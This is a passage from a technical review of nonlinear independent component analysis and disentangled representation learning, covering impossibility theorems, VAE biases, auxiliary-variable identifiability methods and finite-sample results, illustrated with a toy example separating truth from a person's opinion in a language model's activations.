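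In the toy example, requiring the mixing to be post-nonlinear leaves only (t, o). The entry x₁ is 0 whenever Alice is wrong, whether she rejects a true statement or accepts a false one. Suppose that x₁ were an invertible function of a weighted sum of t and to. When Alice is wrong, the sum would have to be the same for true and false statements, so t would need a weight of zero. But when Alice is right, x₁ is √2 for true statements and −√2 for false ones, so t cannot have a weight of zero. The same argument rules out (o, to).

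The conditions on the matrix and the sources matter. Take x₁ = s₁ and x₂ = s₁ + s₂ again, but let both sources have the same exponential distribution. The ratio s₁/(s₁ + s₂) is then independent of the sum, so log x₁ − log x₂ is independent of log x₂. The data therefore fit the true model no better than a post-nonlinear model whose sources are these two quantities.

Taleb and Jutten's method reverses the mixing by applying an adjustable function to each observation to cancel the distortion, and then an unmixing matrix. It chooses the functions and the matrix to minimise the mutual information between the outputs, a measure of dependence that is zero only when they are independent. In linear ICA a rough guess at the source densities often suffices, but here, according to Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja, the method must estimate functions of these densities well. One way of estimating them worked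 only for mild distortions, but a more direct way also worked for strong ones. *Identifiability of post nonlinear mixtures* later proved that the model is identifiable under weak assumptions on the matrix and the source densities.

The other way to make the sources identifiable was to restrict the mixing to conformal maps in two dimensions. A conformal map preserves angles, so close to any point it only rotates, possibly reflects, and scales all directions equally. An example is the map from (s₁, s₂) to (s₁² − s₂², 2s₁s₂), for positive sources. In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, an early conference version of their work, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) showed that with this restriction and some further assumptions the solution is unique up to a rotation, and they conjectured that it is strictly unique. Strict uniqueness matters because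 a rotation can still mix truth with opinion. In 2022, *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* proved that conformal maps are identifiable, as part of a wider return to restricting the mixing.

### Why progress slowed

Neither restriction helped much with data of unknown origin, where there is no reason to expect each sensor to distort its signal separately or the mixing to preserve angles. Hyvärinen and colleagues write that the lack of identifiability hampered research on nonlinear ICA. Methods for general mixtures existed, but each used its own criterion to choose among the solutions, and independent outputs did not show that the choice was right.

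One early method used a self-organising map, which fits a grid to the data so that neighbouring points stay close together and the data spread evenly over the grid. A point's position on the grid gives its two estimated sources. The method has an inductive bias towards simple maps. It can roughly separate uniformly distributed sources, but it distorts others, and Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja warn that its solution may have little to do with the true signals. A refinement called generative topographic mapping allowed other source distributions if the researcher knew them in advance. In one experiment it approximately recovered two signals from three noisy mixtures. A Bayesian alternative fitted a neural network and gave little weight to needlessly complex explanations of the data.

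Computation also limited the grid methods to very small problems. A grid with ten positions per source needs 100 nodes for two sources but 100,000 for five. Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja write that the computational load of nonlinear methods in general grows very rapidly with the number of dimensions.

The negative result also had a gap. In *Publications*, his annotated list of papers, Hyvärinen summarises the 1999 theorem as applying to data without temporal structure. Darmois's construction uses only the distribution of single observations and ignores their order. In 2014, fifteen years later, Sprekeler and colleagues published what Hyvärinen and colleagues call probably the first identifiability proof for general nonlinear mixing, which relied on how each source changes over time.

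## 2013 to 2019: unsupervised disentanglement and its impossibility proof

Deep-learning researchers came to the same problem by studying how neural networks represent data. A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, called its representation. Bengio, Courville and Vincent argued in a 2013 review that these numbers should separate the factors that vary in the data. In photographs, the factors might be pose, position and lighting, each with one or a few coordinates of its own.

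Researchers expected disentangled representations to help classifiers learn new tasks from fewer labelled examples, let engineers remove factors that should not matter, and make it possible to ask how an image would change if a single factor changed (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019, *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*). There was no single accepted definition of disentanglement, but most work shared the intuition that a change in one true factor should change one coordinate of the representation. Many groups tried to achieve this from unlabelled images alone.

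### The variational autoencoder and the beta-VAE

Most of these attempts started from the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in 2013. A VAE has two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder maps an image x to a Gaussian distribution q(z|x) over latent vectors z, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate and no correlation between coordinates. The decoder is trained to reproduce x given a random draw from this distribution. The model also has a prior p(z), a fixed distribution over latent vectors, usually a standard Gaussian with independent coordinates.

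Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal. Each coordinate adds ½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1) to it. A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image adds nothing, but it also gives the decoder no information about the image. A coordinate with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 adds about 2.3, so it helps the objective only if it improves the reconstruction enough to offset that penalty.

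Higgins and colleagues created the beta-VAE in 2017 by multiplying the KL term by a number β greater than 1. Averaged over the data, the KL term equals

I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)),

where I is mutual information and q(z) is the distribution of latent vectors over the whole data set. A larger β therefore pushes q(z) towards the prior, whose coordinates are independent, but it also makes z carry less information about x.

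Kim and Mnih argued that penalising this information is neither necessary nor desirable. Their method, FactorVAE, instead penalises the total correlation, which is the KL divergence between q(z) and the product of its marginal distributions, and is zero only when the coordinates of z are independent. The β-TCVAE penalises the same quantity but estimates it differently. The two versions of DIP-VAE push the covariance matrix of the coordinates towards the identity. AnnealedVAE gradually relaxes a limit on the information in z, so that the network can learn one factor at a time.

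These methods all aimed for a q(z) with independent coordinates. Hyvärinen and Pajunen had shown in 1999 that independence does not determine the factors of a nonlinear mixture, and in 2019 Locatello and colleagues proved a version of this result for disentanglement.

### The theorem and its proof

Their Theorem 1 concerns a vector z of at least two independent factors that have densities. For any such z there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f, from the range of z to itself, with two properties:

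- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- Almost everywhere, ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ is non-zero for all i and j, so every new coordinate depends on every old one.

Locatello and colleagues call z and f(z) completely entangled with each other.

The proof constructs f by first applying to each factor its own distribution function, which makes the factor uniform on [0, 1]. It then applies the inverse of the Gaussian distribution function, which turns each uniform variable into a standard Gaussian. Next, it multiplies the vector of Gaussians by an orthogonal matrix A, such as a rotation, that has no zero entries. Multiplying by an orthogonal matrix keeps the Gaussians independent and standard, so undoing the first two steps returns each coordinate to its original distribution.

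Only A mixes the coordinates, because the other steps act on each one separately. By the chain rule, ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ is therefore Aᵢⱼ multiplied by nonzero numbers. With two latent factors, a rotation by any angle that is not a multiple of a quarter turn is suitable. For more factors, the proof uses the matrices I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a unit vector whose first entry is √α and whose other entries are equal. Each α between 0 and ½ gives a different matrix.

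The theorem does not directly cover the coins t and o because they have no densities. We can replace them with two confidences, the model's and Alice's, that a given statement is true. Suppose the two are independent and uniform on [0, 1], and A is a rotation by 45 degrees.

| Model's and Alice's confidence | As Gaussians | After rotation | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
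| (0.9, 0.5) | (1.28, 0) | (0.91, 0.91) | (0.82, 0.82) |
| (0.5, 0.9) | (0, 1.28) | (−0.91, 0.91) | (0.18, 0.82) |
| (0.9, 0.9) | (1.28, 1.28) | (0, 1.81) | (0.50, 0.97) |

If only the model's confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.9, both new coordinates rise from 0.5 to about 0.82. But across all statements, the new coordinates are independent and uniform, just like the two confidences.

A decoder that first inverts f produces the same distribution of x from f(z) as the original decoder produces from z, so a method given only x cannot determine which model is true. If the method's representation is disentangled with respect to z, it is entangled with respect to f(z).

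### What the theorem adds and what it leaves open

The 1999 construction produces alternative independent components without guaranteeing that they are entangled with the true ones. In the example with x₁ = s₁ and x₂ = s₁ + s₂, it returned the true sources when it started from x₁. Theorem 1 guarantees alternatives in which every coordinate mixes every factor. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that, unlike the 1999 construction, the theorem also allows x to depend on z with some randomness and to have a different number of entries from z.

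The theorem covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also concerns arbitrary generative models, so it does not rule out success on data with a suitable structure. Success then requires inductive biases in both the method and the data. The method must favour some solutions over others, and the favoured solutions must be the true ones for that data.

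A bias toward simple decoders shows why both are necessary. If x is a linear function of the two confidences, the decoder for the rotated coordinates has to undo f, so it is curved, and a method biased toward linear decoders would reject those coordinates. But if the curved decoder had produced the data, the same bias would lead to the wrong factors. In Squires and Ravikumar's terms, f always satisfies the assumptions on the factors, so only assumptions on the mixing, or richer data, can exclude it.

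### Twelve thousand models

Since the theorem leaves room for success in practice, Locatello and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained the six methods described above on seven image data sets, using six regularisation strengths per method and 50 random seeds, for a total of 12,600 combinations. The regularisation strength is a setting such as β that controls the weight of the penalty, and the seed determines the random choices made in training.

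Four of the data sets contain simple shapes, cars, toys or coloured 3D scenes, and three add random colours, noise or patches of Munch's *The Scream* to the simple shapes. The true factors are known in all of them, so the researchers could score every representation with six metrics of disentanglement. One of these, the mutual information gap, measures how much more information the most informative coordinate carries about a factor than the second most informative one does.

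As the penalties grew stronger, the coordinates of random draws from the encoder generally became less correlated, as intended. But researchers normally use the encoder's mean as the representation, and the correlations between the mean's coordinates generally increased. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises the covariances of the means directly.

On average, the choice of objective explained only 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores, and objective and regularisation strength together explained 59 per cent. The random seed accounted for the rest, so a good run with a poor setting often beat a bad run with a good setting. But the effect of the objective varied widely. For one metric, it explained 1 per cent of the variance on the car images and 89 per cent on the *Scream* images.

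The study also tested the claim that disentanglement reduces the number of labelled examples needed. For each representation, the researchers divided a classifier's accuracy after 100 training examples by its accuracy after 10,000. Higher disentanglement scores were not reliably associated with a higher ratio. The researchers caution that few of the models were well disentangled, so the result might differ with better disentangled models.

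*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) is an extended version that covers more than 14,000 models and eight data sets. It adds that the metrics differ systematically in which representations they score as disentangled.

The experiment favoured the methods in one respect, because the true factors were few, independent and uniformly distributed, as the methods assume. But every model used the same convolutional architecture with ten latent coordinates, and the researchers varied only one setting per method. The results are therefore strong evidence against relying on these six objectives, but they provide little evidence about biases that other architectures might have.

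### Choosing a good run

Some runs were good, but a researcher who trained many models would need a way to identify the best one without labels. Locatello and colleagues tested four scores that require no labels: the reconstruction error, the KL term, the full training objective and the total correlation. None tracked the disentanglement scores consistently enough to select a model.

They then tested whether the best settings transfer. In each of 10,000 trials, they chose the method and strength that scored best on one data set and metric, and compared the result on a new random seed with a randomly chosen model. The table shows how often the transferred settings did at least as well.

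| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different metric | 62.6% | 54.9% |

The 80.7 per cent figure requires labels for the data the researcher wants to disentangle. Someone with unlabelled data is closer to the case where both the data set and the metric change, and there the advantage over a random choice almost disappears.

*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) cites a heuristic by Duan and colleagues that selects models by their stability across runs, but runs can still agree on an entangled solution.

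The commentary's other suggestion is to use a small number of labels, which Locatello and others explored in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*. The toy example shows why a few might be enough once the factors have been separated. Linear ICA leaves t, −t, o and −o as candidates for truth, and one labelled statement rules out −t. The candidate o fits the labels only if Alice is right about every labelled statement, and −o fits only if she is wrong about every one. With ten randomly chosen statements, the probability that either fits is about 0.2 per cent. Labels are much less effective if the candidates include every function f from Theorem 1, because some of the infinitely many wrong candidates will fit any small set of labels.

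### Why variational autoencoders sometimes find the factors

The theorem makes it puzzling that VAEs ever succeed at disentanglement. Their prior is a standard Gaussian, which is rotationally symmetric, so the log-likelihood of the data is the same for every rotation of the latent space. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced VAEs' preference for particular rotations to the requirement that the encoder add independent noise to each latent coordinate. Engineers probably imposed this requirement for convenience.

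In a trained VAE, each latent coordinate is usually either inactive or precise, with a small σ. For the precise coordinates, the σ² in the KL term is negligible next to −log σ², and a rotation leaves the sum of the μ² unchanged. So if two rotated versions of a model have the same KL term, they also have the same product of the σs, but the noise can harm reconstruction more in one than in the other.

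Rolínek and colleagues illustrate this with a linear decoder that has columns (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1). The squared lengths of the columns are 50 and 3, so the noise causes an expected squared error of 50σ₁² + 3σ₂². If σ₁σ₂ = 1, the smallest possible error is 2√150, or about 24.5, reached by giving the more influential first coordinate less noise. Rotating the latent space by 45 degrees changes the squared lengths to 30.5 and 22.5 and raises the smallest possible error to about 52.4. The best rotation makes the columns perpendicular and lowers the error to about 23.2.

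For a nonlinear decoder, the same argument applies to its Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives that describes the decoder near a given point. The Jacobian's columns are provably orthogonal at every optimum of a simplified training problem. In an experiment on simple shapes, a beta-VAE with the usual encoder scored 0.33 on average for disentanglement. When the encoder could add correlated noise, which removes the preference for particular axes, the score fell to 0.12.

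Principal component analysis has a similar bias and the same weakness. In the toy example, the decoder's columns for t and o are perpendicular and equally long, so the noise does the same harm at every angle and does not push the VAE to align with truth. The bias would favour the right axes if truth had a larger effect on the activation than Alice's opinion and the two directions were still perpendicular. If they were not perpendicular, it would favour axes that mix truth and opinion.

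### Local isometry

Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021) replied in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* with conditions under which recovery is provable. A mapping g from factors to observations is locally isometric if a small change in the factors always causes a change of the same size in the observations (JᵀJ = I, where J is the Jacobian of g). If g is locally isometric and the factors are independent, sufficiently non-Gaussian and have a connected range, unlabelled data determine the factors up to their order and a separate rescaling of each.

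The method first uses Hessian eigenmaps, an algorithm from 2003 or earlier for studying curved surfaces in high-dimensional data, to fit a flat patch around each data point and align the patches. With infinite data, this recovers the factors up to a linear map, which linear ICA then removes. In one example, the data are images of a white square at random positions on a black background. The first step returns two mixtures of the square's horizontal and vertical positions, and linear ICA separates the two positions.

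Requiring the mapping from factors to data to be locally isometric, meaning that it preserves small distances, rules out the functions f in Theorem 1. If two such mappings produce the same data from factors on a connected range, the change from one set of factors to the other also preserves small distances, so it must be a rigid motion. For two factors uniform on a square, the only rigid motions that preserve the distribution are the eight combinations of swapping and flipping the factors.

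The theorem also covers factors that satisfy isometry only after a linear mixing or a rescaling, such as taking the logarithm of the square's positions. Horan and colleagues tested the method on eight sets of realistic images made with an image generator, each with two known factors. On pictures of a cat that varied in pose and fur colour, the recovered coordinates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the true factors, compared with 0.39 for one of the baseline autoencoders. The method found the factors in all eight sets, while the baseline autoencoders did no better than principal component analysis.

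It is harder to say how often real data satisfy the condition. Horan and colleagues point out that an isometric description can approximate any smooth surface of data as closely as one likes. But they acknowledge that the description also has to match the factors the researcher wants, and its existence does not ensure that.

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Recent work accepts the theorem and looks for restrictions on the mixing that could replace independence. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) defines factors by how they act on the data. It proves that groups of factors are identifiable under minimal assumptions about their distribution, even for some mappings that are not one-to-one.

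Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) present their results in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* as a challenge to the impossibility claim. They assume that the columns of the Jacobian are orthogonal everywhere, which is weaker than isometry because the columns may have any length. They also assume a technical condition that excludes effects that appear only when several factors vary together. Under these assumptions, independent factors are identifiable up to order and a separate transformation of each if at most one is Gaussian. The same holds for dependent factors on a bounded range if every combination of their values can occur.

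Their example of a ball on a field shows why the last condition is necessary. The ball can be described by its horizontal and vertical position or by its distance and direction from the centre, and both pairs of factors have orthogonal effects. On a rectangular field, every combination of horizontal and vertical position occurs, but the largest distances occur only towards the corners, so the condition selects horizontal and vertical position. On a round field, it would favour distance and direction.

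Simon and colleagues trained 720 models on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. Models with an orthogonality penalty often recovered the factors almost perfectly, while those without it fitted the data equally well but did not recover the factors. In a second experiment, they replaced the usual encoder noise of a beta-VAE with a more flexible distribution, much as Rolínek and colleagues had done. One disentanglement score fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on simple shapes and from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3D scenes.

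These results do not contradict Theorem 1, which concerns arbitrary mixing. Orthogonality is the kind of inductive bias the theorem requires, and the artificial data satisfied it by design. Whether the factors of natural data also satisfy it is an empirical question, which Simon and colleagues partly avoid by making orthogonality part of the definition of a factor. They also leave open how to enforce orthogonality efficiently in high dimensions.

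*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) studies empirically which biases help. It compares models of atoms and molecules and finds that the training objective, a supervised bias, mattered more than the architecture for separating geometry from composition. Geometry and composition were known in advance, so this was an easier task than discovering the factors.

In the toy example, the conditions of Simon and colleagues would allow Alice to be well informed, as long as every combination of her confidence and the model's still occurs. They would also require truth and opinion to affect the activation in perpendicular directions, and nothing in the theory implies that this holds in a language model.

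## From 2016: recovery with an auxiliary variable

The impossibility proofs of 1999 and 2019 both concern a single distribution of x, but real data often come from several. Brain activity changes over an hour of recording, and statements collected from several sources are more often true in some than in others. From 2016, Aapo Hyvärinen and co-authors proved that such differences can determine the factors even when the mixing function is nonlinear and unknown.

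The researcher has to observe an auxiliary variable u along with each x, such as the time segment or the data set that x came from. The proofs make three assumptions:

- For any given value of u, the factors are independent.
- The mixing function is the same for every value of u.
- The distributions of the factors change with u in enough different ways.

The first assumption allows the factors to be dependent in the pooled data. Suppose t and o are independent fair coins in one data set. In another of equal size, 80 per cent of the statements are true and Alice agrees with 70 per cent, again independently. In the pooled data, t and o are positively correlated, because the second data set has more true statements and more statements that Alice agrees with.

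### How the unknown Jacobian cancels

Let g be the inverse of the mixing function f, so that s = g(x). The log-density of x at a given u is

log p(x|u) = Σᵢ log pᵢ(sᵢ|u) + log |det Jg(x)|,

where Jg is the Jacobian of g. The last term measures how much g stretches or shrinks volumes near x. Nobody can compute it without knowing f, but it doesn't contain u, because the mixing is the same for every u. Subtracting the log-densities at two values of u therefore removes it:

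log p(x|u₁) − log p(x|u₀) = Σᵢ [log pᵢ(sᵢ|u₁) − log pᵢ(sᵢ|u₀)].

The researcher can estimate the left side from data without knowing f. The right side is a sum of functions that each depend on one factor. Each additional value of u gives another such equation.

Suppose two Gaussian factors, s₁ and s₂, have mean 0 and variances (1, 1) in the first of three time segments, (4, 1) in the second and (4, 4) in the third. The log-ratio of the second segment's density to the first's is ⅜s₁² − log 2, and the log-ratio of the third's to the first's is ⅜(s₁² + s₂²) − log 4. Even without knowing the variances, a researcher knows that s₁² and s₂² are linear combinations of the two log-ratios, plus constants. Since s₁² and s₂² are independent within each segment and not Gaussian, linear ICA can separate them.

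### Time-contrastive learning

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, estimated the log-ratios with an ordinary classifier. They cut a time series into segments and trained a neural network to tell which segment each data point came from. For two segments of the same length, Bayes' rule implies that the best possible classifier gives odds of p(x|u₁) to p(x|u₀), so a well-trained network must have learned the log-ratios.

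The network computes features h(x) in its last hidden layer, and a linear read-out turns them into a score for each segment. After training, the researcher discards the read-out and keeps the features. Hyvärinen and Morioka proved that, if the log-density of each factor changes between segments only through a multiple λᵢ(u) of a fixed function q, then

(q(s₁), …, q(sₙ)) = A h(x) + d

for some invertible matrix A and constant vector d. Linear ICA then removes A. For Gaussian factors with changing variances, q is a negative multiple of the square, as in the example above.

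The proof requires that no factor's changes in λᵢ are a weighted sum of the other factors' changes, which takes at least n + 1 segments. A factor whose distribution never changes can't meet this condition. Hyvärinen and Morioka show that the method then recovers only the factors that do change, so it would not recover truth if every data set had the same share of true statements.

Squaring also loses the sign of each factor. In principle the researcher can recover it, because the points where sᵢ = 0 divide the space of observations into two halves, and either half can be called positive. Hyvärinen and Morioka concede that this step may be very difficult.

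They tested the method on 20 artificial sources with segments of 512 points. When the mixing was nonlinear, the features correlated with the true q(sᵢ) much more strongly than those of a kernel method, a denoising autoencoder or a linear method. Recovery improved with more segments and worsened as the mixing network got deeper.

They also trained it on magnetic recordings of nine people's resting brain activity. In separate sessions, a simple classifier used the ten learned features to predict whether a person was receiving sounds, images, touches or nothing, and it was consistently more accurate than with features from the other methods. The features are therefore useful, but nobody knows the true sources of brain activity, so this test can't show that the method recovered them.

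### From time segments to any auxiliary variable

*Nonlinear ICA of Temporally Dependent Stationary Sources* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2017) covers series whose distribution never changes. Its method, permutation-contrastive learning, uses the recent past of the series as u and trains a network to distinguish short windows of real data from windows with the time points shuffled. The method recovers the factors if each depends strongly enough on its own past, and in a way that differs from a Gaussian process. The factors may all have the same distribution, whereas the 2014 proof by Sprekeler and colleagues required each factor to have a different pattern of correlation over time. For Gaussian factors, the method estimates only the nonlinear part of the mixing.

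Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, combined both methods into one with an arbitrary u. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Collect the real pairs (x, u).
2. Make false pairs (x, u*) by shuffling the values of u among the data points.
3. Train a network to tell real pairs from false ones, using a score of the form Σᵢ ψᵢ(hᵢ(x), u).

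Each feature hᵢ enters the score separately because the factors are assumed to be independent given u. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the score converges to log p(x|u) − log p(x). The Jacobian term appears in both log-densities, so it cancels.

The proof then uses second derivatives, as in the proof for linear ICA. Let y = h(x) be the features and write each true factor as a function of them, sᵢ = vᵢ(y). Differentiate the score with respect to yⱼ and then with respect to another feature yₖ. Since each ψᵢ depends on only one feature, the result is zero. Applying the same derivatives to the log-densities gives

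Σᵢ [(log pᵢ)″ · (∂vᵢ/∂yⱼ)(∂vᵢ/∂yₖ) + (log pᵢ)′ · ∂²vᵢ/∂yⱼ∂yₖ] = c(y),

where only the derivatives of log pᵢ depend on u. At a given y, this is a linear equation in 2n unknowns, namely the n products of first derivatives and the n mixed second derivatives. Subtracting the equation for one value of u from the equations for 2n others removes c(y) and leaves 2n equations with zero on the right. If these equations are linearly independent, all the unknowns are zero. No factor then depends on two features, so each feature is an invertible function of one factor.

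This is why the general theorem needs 2n + 1 values of u, which is 5 for two factors and 201 for a hundred. Hyvärinen and colleagues call the linear independence requirement the Assumption of Variability and regard it as the theorem's only assumption that is not weak or natural.

A second theorem applies when each factor's log-density changes only through the weights on k fixed functions of that factor (its sufficient statistics). It requires nk + 1 values of the auxiliary variable and recovers the statistics only up to a linear map. A Gaussian factor has k = 1 if only its variance changes, and k = 2 if its mean and variance both change. When k = 1, only this theorem applies, because the Assumption of Variability can't hold. The log-density differences vary in at most n directions, and the proof that uses the assumption requires 2n.

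In simulations, Hyvärinen and colleagues arranged five factors on a two-dimensional grid, varied their spread with position and used the position as u. With 65,536 data points, the method did about as well as time-contrastive learning. The theorem requires the features to be an invertible function of x, but the method worked even though the experiment did not enforce this.

Class labels, accompanying text or experimental conditions can also serve as u, but a function of x can't. In the toy example, suppose u is the first entry of the activation, x₁ = (t + o)/√2. Among statements with x₁ = 0, Alice is always wrong, so o = −t, and the factors are no longer independent given u. The auxiliary variable has to contain information that x doesn't. It must also be available, but in many time series nobody knows where one segment ends and the next begins. *Hidden Markov Nonlinear ICA* (2020) addresses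 this by modeling the data as switching between unobserved states, so nobody has to divide the series by hand.

### The identifiable variational autoencoder

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues applied the same idea to the VAE in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019). Their identifiable VAE replaces the fixed prior with p(z|u), under which the coordinates of z are independent given u. A network learns how this prior depends on u, and training otherwise works as usual. The theory allows noisy observations and fewer factors than observed variables.

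With nk + 1 suitable values of u, the statistics are again identifiable up to a linear map. Khemakhem and colleagues also showed that if k is at least 2, and the mixing and the statistics are smooth enough, only the order of the factors and a separate transformation of each remain undetermined. For k = 1 the same holds if the statistic rises in some places and falls in others, as the square does.

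The exception is Gaussian factors whose means change with u while their variances stay the same. As in linear ICA, independent Gaussians with variance 1 stay independent when rotated. The rotation changes only their means, whatever the value of u, so extra data sets don't help. If truth and opinion were Gaussian factors and only their means differed between data sets, a method could recover the plane that contains them without finding the truth axis in it.

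Khemakhem and colleagues tested the model on data with five factors and 40 segments of 1,000 points each. The recovered factors had an average correlation of more than 0.95 with the true ones, while an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE failed to recover them. Only the identifiable VAE had access to the segment labels, so the comparison shows what u contributes.

The published paper also claimed a proof for discrete observations. Its authors later found an error and withdrew the claim, although their simulations still suggest that recovery is possible. The toy activation is discrete, so proving recovery for it needs a separate argument.

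### The toy example with a second data set

In the first data set, t and o are independent fair coins. With unrestricted mixing, the pairs of factors (t, o), (t, to) and (o, to) all fit, where the product to is +1 when Alice is right. In the second data set, 80 per cent of statements are true, Alice still agrees with half of them, and the mixing is the same. Two variables that each take two values are independent exactly when their covariance is zero, so the covariances in the table show which pairs still fit.

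| Pair | 50% true, 50% agreed | 80% true, 50% agreed | 80% true, 70% agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (t, o) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (t, to) | 0 | 0 | 0.26 |
| (o, to) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The second data set rules out (o, to). Most of its statements are true, so Alice is usually right when she agrees and usually wrong when she disagrees, which makes o and to dependent. Both remaining pairs include t, so the data determine t up to its sign, but they don't determine whether the other factor is o, Alice's opinion, or to, whether she is right. If she also agrees with 70 per cent of the statements in the second data set, only (t, o) remains.

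Unequal coins rule out these pairs even in a single data set, so the first data set only provides a comparison. In the middle column, t is the coordinate whose share changes. A researcher who knows that the second data set contains more true statements can therefore name t and fix its sign. This example does not show whether any such variable is available for a language model.

Continuous factors are harder, and two data sets are never enough to identify two of them. Let a and b be the model's and Alice's confidence that a statement is true, both uniform on [0, 1] in the first data set. In the second, a has density 2a and b has density 2b, so high values are more common. The log-ratio of the two data sets' densities is log 4 + log(ab), which depends only on the product ab.

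The Darmois construction now gives a false pair of factors. The first is the rank of ab in the first data set, and the second is the rank of a among points with the same product. These ranks are independent and uniform in the first data set. In the second data set, the density changes by a factor of 4ab, which depends only on the first rank, so the ranks are still independent. The false factors fit both data sets, but the first has the same value for confidences of (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9).

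A third data set, in which only the distribution of a has changed, gives a second log-ratio, log 2 + log a. If each log-density changes only by a multiple of one fixed function, here the logarithm, the two log-ratios determine log a and log b up to a linear map. Linear ICA then removes this map. The general theorem does not make this assumption about the log-densities, but it needs at least five data sets, and the distributions have to change in more varied ways.

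### Too little variation, or a mixing that changes

Having many data sets does not help if the factors always change together. Suppose two Gaussian factors with mean 0 have variances that differ between data sets but always equal each other. The distance of a point (s₁, s₂) from the origin and its direction are then independent in every data set, so they fit the data as well as s₁ and s₂ do. Truth and opinion could be just as hard to separate if data sets with more true statements always contained proportionally more statements that Alice accepts.

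The Jacobian term cancels only if the mixing stays the same. Suppose that the first data set has the usual toy activations. In the second, 80 per cent of statements are true, Alice agrees with half of the statements, and the sign of x₂ is reversed. The coordinate (x₁ − x₂)/√2 is then Alice's opinion o in the first data set and truth t in the second. A researcher who assumes a constant mixing sees two independent coins in both data sets, with this coordinate moving from 50 to 80 per cent. The researcher would naturally conclude that the coordinate is truth in both, and could not detect the mistake from the fit.

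Hyvärinen and Morioka had a related problem with the brain recordings. A network trained to distinguish all segments of all sessions mainly learned artefacts that differed between sessions and people. They solved this by giving each session its own read-out, so that the shared features only had to distinguish segments within a session.

### Finite samples

All of these theorems assume unlimited data. Lyu and Fu gave the first analysis of limited data in *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022). They note that every step of the 2019 proof needs infinite data, because the score equals the log-ratio only in the limit and derivatives require the equation to hold at every point of a continuous region. They replaced the derivatives with differences between nearby points and derived an error bound that shrinks as a power of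 the number of samples. The bound also reflects that a more flexible network can represent the log-ratio better but needs more data.

Their measure of error is the size of the mixed second derivatives ∂²vᵢ/∂yⱼ∂yₖ, which are zero if every factor depends on only one feature. A small value doesn't by itself show that the factors are separate, because these derivatives are also zero for linear mixtures such as s₁ = y₁ + y₂. The 2019 proof rules out such mixtures through the products of first derivatives.

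Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, a preprint from April, claims that the number of samples needed for an error ε is proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/(ε²Δ), where d is the number of factors, δ is the permitted probability of failure and Δ measures how much the distributions vary with u. Halving the error would take four times as many samples, and doubling Δ would halve the number needed.

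Jiang's simulations matched the predictions for d and Δ almost perfectly, but not the one for ε. The error should fall as n^(−0.5), where n is the number of samples. Among 15 configurations, Jiang highlights a large model as the first in which the error fell at all, but it fell only as n^(−0.0014). At that rate, a thousand times more data would reduce the error by about 1 per cent, instead of the predicted 97 per cent. Jiang attributes the gap to training that stops short of the best solution. That may be right, but the predicted rate then gives little guidance on how much data a real network needs.

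With limited data, a classifier can also be accurate without recovering the factors. Khemakhem and colleagues built an artificial example in which one observed variable, x₂, had a very different mean in each segment. Time-contrastive learning identified the segments accurately from x₂ alone, without unmixing, and did not recover the factors. The identifiable VAE did recover them, because its objective requires a model of the whole distribution of x. Data sets of statements that differ in some obvious respect, such as topic, could give a classifier the same shortcut.

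### Environments and interventions

The theorems above also fail if the factors are dependent given u, as they would be if Alice were well informed. Causal representation learning, the study of how to recover hidden variables that may influence one another, covers this case. Researchers use data from several environments, or from interventions that change one variable's causal mechanism and leave the others unchanged. Taking the log-ratio again cancels the terms that stay the same.

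Suppose that half of all statements are true, and that Alice agrees with 90 per cent of the true ones and 10 per cent of the false ones. The correlation between t and o is 0.8. In a second environment, 80 per cent of statements are true, but Alice judges them as before. The joint probability is p(t)p(o|t), and only p(t) has changed, so each activation from a true statement becomes 1.6 times as common and each one from a false statement becomes 0.4 times as common. The researcher can use these ratios to separate true statements from false ones without assuming independence, but must assume that only one mechanism changed.

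Intervening on Alice so that she decides by tossing a coin gives a different split. The activations where she was right become 0.56 times as common, and those where she was wrong become five times as common. This ratio varies with the product *to* instead of *o*, because it depends on both her opinion and its cause. All three data sets also fit an account in which the factors are *t* and *to*, which are independent throughout. Someone who insisted on independent factors would choose this account, which is right about truth but replaces Alice's opinion with her accuracy.

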